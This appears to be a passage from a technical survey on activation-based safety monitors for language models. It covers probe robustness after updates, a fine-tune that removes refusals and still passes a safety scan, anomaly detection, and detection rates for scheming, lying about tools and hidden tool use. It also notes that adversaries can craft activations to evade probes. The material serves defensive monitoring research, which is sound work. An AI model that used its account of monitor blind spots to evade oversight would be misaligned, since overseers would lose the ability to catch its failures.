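The same messages can produce different activations after a developer updates the model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models and tested them, unchanged, after twelve kinds of update. Storing the model's weights at lower precision, which makes the model cheaper to run, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning lowered it by that much in 43% to 54% of cases.

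The frequency of these drops also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Drops of this size occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. AUROC also understated the loss in performance. For high-stakes probes, median AUROC loss was 0.014, while the median loss in detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate was 12 percentage points.

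Retraining the probes on the new activations recovered most of the loss, so the activations still contained the information but represented it differently. In a separate test, Duan got the same benefit without labels by realigning the updated model's activations with the original ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. After fine-tuning a model, a developer should therefore retest the monitor and try realignment before labelling new examples. The evidence comes from models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and larger changes to a model might be harder to repair.

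### More labels, different labels, or neither

Before paying for more labels, a builder should find out whether labels are the problem.

| What the builder sees | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error on new examples from the training source is still falling as labels are added | Noise in the weights | More labels of the same kind |
| The probe does well on the training source and ranks examples from a new source badly | A false cue or a missing kind of failure | Labels from the new source, or examples that break the cue |
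| The probe ranks the new source well but raises too many or too few alarms | A shift in all the scores | A new threshold set on live normal examples |
| Attacks disappear in long prompts | Dilution across tokens | A different rule for combining tokens |
| Hundreds or thousands of labels for the exact target do not help at any layer | The probe cannot read the state | A different signal |

A small trial can separate the first two causes. The builder collects about 64 labelled examples from the new source, adds half of them to the training set and tests on the rest. For comparison, the builder trains a second probe with 32 extra examples from the old source instead. If only the new examples help, the labelling budget should go to the new source. With 32 test examples, the trial will detect only a large difference.

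Labels can't help when the activations don't contain the information the monitor needs. In the share-price example, nothing in the conversation shows that a company will trade on the reply, so no layer can represent it. The builder has to account for that fact separately, for instance by using a lower threshold for every conversation in a trading product.

In other cases the model behaves differently but the activations at the probed layer look normal. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) scanned 14 models for signs that someone had removed their safety training. The scan measures how far apart the activations lie for 16 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. The two groups were at least 4.5 standard deviations apart in six of seven models trained to follow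 instructions, but usually less than 1.5 apart in models without safety training.

A version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to remove refusals passed the scan even though it complied with about 97% of 20 harmful requests, compared with 57% for the original. Its activations for harmful and harmless requests were 5.45 standard deviations apart, compared with 5.67 in the original, and at least 4.0 apart at every layer scanned, from 20% to 90% of the way through the model. The fine-tuning also preserved the direction of the difference. A probe that reads this difference would still recognise harmful requests in the altered model, but a developer could not use its score to predict whether the model would refuse.

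Messenger's conclusion that probing activations in the middle layers can't detect this kind of change is broader than the evidence supports. The scan measured one contrast on a few pairs of requests and did not train a probe to predict compliance. Unless the fine-tuning changed only the output weights, the model's different answers must come from different activations somewhere. A probe trained on examples of refusal and compliance might find that difference in the last layers or while the model writes its answer. If the aim is only to catch harmful answers, a classifier run on the answer text avoids the need to find the difference in activations.

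Adversaries can also make a model produce activations that evade a probe, so a monitor that passes all these checks still needs other safeguards.

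## Monitoring for failures that are rare or have never been seen

A developer releasing a new model may have no labelled example of the failure that matters most, because it has not happened yet or nobody has noticed it. Once someone confirms a first case, the developer has to recognise the next one quickly, and then find more in live traffic without paying people to read all of it.

### Before anyone has seen the failure

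One option is to train the probe on stand-ins, such as a model prompted to lie, harmful conversations written by a language model, or models trained to misbehave. This works only if the stand-ins resemble the real failure. The lie detectors in *Did you lie?*, for example, did well on prompted lies but much worse on models that had learned to lie in training.

Anomaly detection needs no guess about the failure. It learns what activations look like in normal conversations and flags any that differ. A common version uses the Mahalanobis distance:

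1. Run the model on thousands of normal conversations and take one activation from each, for example at the last token.
2. Compute the mean μ of these activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much they vary in each direction.
3. For a new activation h, compute √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)). Multiplying by the inverse of Σ converts raw differences into numbers of standard deviations.
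4. Raise an alarm if this distance is above a threshold set on other normal conversations.

Suppose activations have two independent entries with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An activation 10 units from the mean on the first entry has a distance of 1, while one only 5 units away on the second has a distance of 5.

Detectors built without labels are less accurate because they can't single out the direction that matters. Suppose a failure shifts activations by 5 standard deviations along one direction. A probe along that direction would have an AUROC above 0.999. The Mahalanobis distance adds up the variation in every direction, so noise from the other directions partly hides the shift. If the noise is normally distributed, its AUROC is about 0.93 in 50 dimensions and only 0.58 in 4,096.

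Anomaly detectors do better than this, so real failures seem to shift activations in more than one direction. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* fitted several detectors to about 165,000 safe responses from each of six models and tested them on harmful answers, hateful language and jailbreaks. One groups safe responses into clusters by their sparse autoencoder features and measures how far a new response is from the nearest cluster centre. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false-positive rate, with a linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples for comparison.

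| Model | Mahalanobis distance | Cluster distance | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 26% | 29% | 88% |
| Ministral-8B | 46% | 68% | 96% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 46% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 43% | 96% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 42% | 54% | 95% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 64% | 26% | 94% |

The AUROCs are much closer than the shares of failures caught. On Llama-3-8B, the supervised probe caught twice as many failures as the cluster method, but their AUROCs were 0.972 and 0.937.

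Results also vary by task. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two models to answer correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. The detectors learned from easy questions with correct answers and were tested on whether they flagged use of the faulty rule on hard questions. On Llama-3.1-8B, their average AUROC was 0.89 to 0.97 on arithmetic tasks, but 0.49 on city populations and 0.53 on sentiment.

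The same study included a stand-in, a probe trained to separate common misconceptions from correct statements. On Mistral-7B the probe averaged 0.64 and the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.82. This result favours anomaly detection over only this particular stand-in, and repeating a misconception differs from following a faulty rule.

### Unusual does not mean unsafe

A developer can also combine the two approaches, as Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) did in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained a guard model by fine-tuning a language model on 85,164 conversations to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They left seven kinds of failure out of the training data and tested on those. They then added a weighted Mahalanobis distance, computed from the guard model's activations, to the guard model's score. They set the weight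 without using the unseen failures, by choosing the largest value that did not reduce detection of familiar ones.

The table shows detection rates for a guard based on Gemma-2-9B, at a 1% false-positive rate on familiar safe conversations.

| Unseen failure | Guard alone | Guard and Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
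| Hiding tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Average | 31.3% | 38.1% |

The anomaly score improved detection of every kind of failure, but three kinds still went almost entirely undetected. Training on more kinds of failure did not reliably solve this either. Feng and colleagues added six of the seven kinds to the training data and tested the guard on the seventh. Pooling the six clearly helped with hidden tool use and scheming. For most of the other kinds, the guard caught little more than separate guards, each trained on one extra kind, caught together.

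The combined monitor also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, while the guard alone flagged none. The detector was fitted to English, so Swahili conversations register as unusual, and it cannot distinguish harmless differences from harmful ones. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the normal examples reduced the false-positive rate to 7.6% without lowering overall detection of failures. The benchmark has no harmful conversations in Swahili, so it is unclear whether the repaired detector would classify those as normal too.

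The cluster method in *Local Sparsity* had the same weakness. On two unfamiliar sets of harmless text, it raised false alarms on 12% to 92% of examples, depending on the model. Rescaling the scores separately in each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones, lowered the false-alarm rate to 4.1% or less. But 1% of the unsafe examples was about 3,000 labelled failures, so a developer who has seen no failures can't use this fix.

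### After one confirmed failure

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how well a developer could block a type of jailbreak after seeing a single example of it. They used six attack strategies, and their most effective defence worked as follows:

1. Take one successful attack of each type.
2. Have Llama-3.1-70B summarise the strategy and imitate the attack with other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per type.
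3. Fine-tune Llama Guard 2, a text classifier with 8 billion parameters, on the original attacks, the imitations and ordinary prompts.
4. Set the threshold so that the system refuses about as many ordinary prompts as before.

The success rate of new attacks of the same types fell by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions of those attacks fell by a factor of more than 15. The alterations were substantial. In one type, for example, the training attacks encoded requests with a Caesar cipher or as ASCII codes, and the altered ones used Morse code. But every altered attack belonged to one of the six known types, so the test doesn't show how the classifier would handle a seventh type.

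Much of the improvement came from the imitations. Without them, the average success rate across both tests was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with all 1,000 attempts. This seems to conflict with Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam experiment, in which adding ten or twenty synthetic emails per real one made probes worse. One possible reason for the difference is that a jailbreak strategy has a recognisable form. A language model can keep that form and change the request, which teaches the classifier to ignore the request. When the only example is a single unexplained deception, nobody knows which features the imitations should keep.

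These classifiers take text as input, so the factor of 240 may not apply to activation monitors. The defence most like a probe was a logistic regression on text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes from each prompt. Its performance dropped more on altered attacks than the fine-tuned classifier's did.

The closest experiments with activations used more than one example. Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 new references to catch a previously missed jailbreak family on three of four models, and McKenzie and colleagues used 32 examples to adapt a probe to a new setting. In *Local Sparsity*, rescaling with about ten labelled examples of each kind raised the cluster method's AUROC from 0.27–0.75 to 0.73–0.89 on tests that included the unfamiliar harmless text. Adapting an activation monitor quickly therefore looks feasible, but it probably takes tens of examples rather than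 one.

### Choosing which traffic to label

Live traffic can supply those examples, but labelling it at random is too slow to be practical. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a failure, people have to label about 100,000 conversations for each failure they find. At a minute per conversation, that takes about 1,700 hours.

A monitor can narrow the search. Suppose the 0.1% of conversations with the highest scores contain half of all failures. Out of ten million conversations, people would label 10,000 and find 50 of the 100 failures, at a cost of 200 labels or a little over three hours each. In general,

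labels per failure found = share of traffic labelled / (failure rate × share of failures it contains)

Even a weak monitor greatly reduces labelling costs. The next table shows what labelling the top 0.1% would cost with monitors of different quality, calculated using the toy model.

| AUROC of the monitor | Share of failures in the top 0.1% | Labels per failure found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
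| 0.76 | 1.8% | 5,500 |
| 0.92 | 14% | 730 |
| 0.98 | 46% | 220 |

So a probe that is too inaccurate to block anything may still be accurate enough to select what people read. With a probe whose AUROC is 0.98, finding the 16 positives in McKenzie and colleagues' set of 32 would take about 3,500 labels instead of 1.6 million.

The drawback is that the monitor finds failures like those it was trained on. Suppose 50 of the 100 failures are of a familiar kind, and 90% of those 50 are among the 10,000 conversations the monitor scores highest (the top 0.1%). Labelling those 10,000 finds 45 familiar failures. The other 50 failures are of a new kind that the monitor scores like ordinary conversations, so there is only a 5% chance of finding any of them. Retraining on the 45 makes the monitor better at recognising the familiar kind, but the next batch is still unlikely to include the new kind.

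Random sampling removes this bias, but a random sample of 10,000 conversations also has only about a 5% chance of including one of the new failures. It is more useful for finding new failures that are more common than expected. If a new kind occurred once in 1,000 conversations, the same sample would contain about ten.

For rare new failures, anomaly scores are a better guide to which conversations to label. If the 0.1% of conversations with the highest anomaly scores contained just 10% of the new kind, people would find five in 10,000 labels, or one per 2,000, compared with one per 200,000 when labelling at random. False alarms matter less here, because each one uses up a label rather than blocking a user. People can also add the conversations they label as harmless to the detector's normal examples, as with the Swahili ones.

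Sampling for diversity helps too. The developer groups the selected conversations by the similarity of their activations, labels a few from each group, and labels more wherever a failure appears. This avoids labelling many near-copies of one conversation. In *Local Sparsity*, half of the unsafe responses fell in two to nine clusters out of 50 to 200, so finding a failure would be a good reason to check the conversations near it.

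When a developer combines these samples, the share of failures among the labels no longer matches the share in the traffic. The developer should weight each conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection, so one chosen with a probability of 1 in 1,000 counts as 1,000 conversations.

### Active learning and self-labelling

Active learning retrains the classifier as labels arrive and uses it to choose what people label next. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) used active learning to sort more than 270,000 prompts into categories of attack, with a logistic regression on text embeddings. People first labelled a random sample, or searched for prompts similar to a chosen text if the category was very rare. They then repeatedly labelled the prompt closest to the classifier's decision boundary. Each category took 100 to 200 labels, and the later prompts were often edge cases, such as a prompt mixing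 English and Arabic in the category for other languages.

The same rule could waste labels when a failure occurs only once in 100,000 conversations. If the classifier gives both classes equal total weight, its boundary in the toy model lies halfway between them, where failures and normal conversations are equally likely to get a given score. A conversation at the boundary is therefore no more likely to be a failure than one chosen at random. Labelling conversations there can improve how the classifier handles normal ones, but a developer who needs more examples of the failure should label the highest-scoring conversations first.

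Some monitors can also retrain on their own labels. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated across ten months. A text classifier trained on the first month gradually missed more attacks. Retraining it every week on its own labels reduced the share of attacks missed from 4% to 0.3% at a 0.1% false-positive rate. This worked as well as having people label all the earlier prompts.

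It worked partly because jailbreaks made up a sixth of the data. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, only about 0.5% of the prompts the classifier labelled as jailbreaks would be harmless. If one conversation in 100,000 contained a failure, over 99% of the monitor's alarms would be false at the same false-positive rate, and retraining the monitor on those alarms without human review would train it to flag normal conversations.

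Self-labelling also fails when an attack is completely new. Piet and colleagues therefore added a search that needs no labels. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request, attaches the jailbreak to other harmful requests, and checks whether a model answers them. The search found some attacks that the retrained classifier missed. A similar test for deception would need a way to tell whether the model had deceived anyone, which is the original labelling problem.

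### What carries over to a new model

Wu and Wei point out that each new model needs its own probe. The old and new models' activations may not even have the same number of entries, so the developer must run the labelled texts through the new model and fit the weights again. How much labelling this requires depends on what the labels describe.

| What the label records | What can be reused | What must be redone |
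|---|---|---|
| A harmful request or attempted jailbreak | Text and label | Activations |
| A false statement from a database | Text and label | Activations |
| A wrong answer by the old model | Question and answer key | The new model's answer and its grade |
| A successful jailbreak | Prompt | The new model's answer and its grade |
| A lie by the old model | The situation, and the label if the conversation contains the truth | A check of what the new model believes, and often its reply |

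In the last case, a few confirmed failures can lose much of their value. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only false answers to questions the model could answer correctly. A new model might not lie in the same situation, or it might not know the answer, which would make the same false statement a mistake rather than a lie. The old transcript can still serve as an off-policy example, but the developer has no proof that the new model's own deception would produce similar activations.

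The threshold also has to be reset using the new model's normal traffic. An anomaly detector is easier to move to a new model because it needs only normal conversations, but its performance may not carry over. On questions about city populations, Johnston and colleagues' detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.91 on Mistral-7B but 0.49 on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Is a monitor built from a few examples worth relying on?

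The argument in favour is that needing few labels allows a fast response. A developer with a few confirmed failures and thousands of normal transcripts can train a probe in an afternoon. In the toy model, finding the next failure with a probe that has an AUROC of 0.92 takes less than a hundredth of the labelling that random sampling takes. Each failure found can improve the probe and reduce the labelling needed to find the next. Otherwise, the developer may have no monitor for a rare failure until it has hundreds of examples, which could take years.

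But someone has to notice the first failure without the monitor's help, and by then it has already caused harm. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate when a single harmful output can do serious damage. Johnston and colleagues similarly consider anomaly detection more promising for reducing a failure over time than for catching it on its first appearance. Rapid response is therefore most useful against failures that recur in similar forms and do limited harm each time.

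The argument against such a monitor is that it creates false confidence, because developers can easily mistake a lack of alarms for safety. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that last month's traffic contained one failure, and the monitor raised no alarm. If the monitor detects 90% of failures of that kind, the chance falls to 9%. If it detects 3%, about the rate at which Feng and colleagues' combined monitor caught lies about tools, the chance falls only to 49%. A developer with five known failures, all alike, can't tell which detection rate applies to a new kind of failure.

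*Local Sparsity* warns that operators who see too many false alarms may loosen the threshold, which also lets more real failures through. It advises against replacing supervised detectors with unsupervised ones.

Defenders of few-example monitors can reply that the mistake is concluding too much when the monitor flags nothing. A developer can state which kinds of failure the monitor has caught in tests, treat its detection rate for all others as unknown, and keep labelling random and anomalous conversations after deployment. This answers the objection only if the labelling continues. A team that stops reading traffic because it has a monitor may be worse off, since it has replaced a search for any failure with a search for the few kinds it already knew. If a single failure would be catastrophic, the developer also needs safeguards that don't depend on detecting it, such as limits on what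 the model can access.
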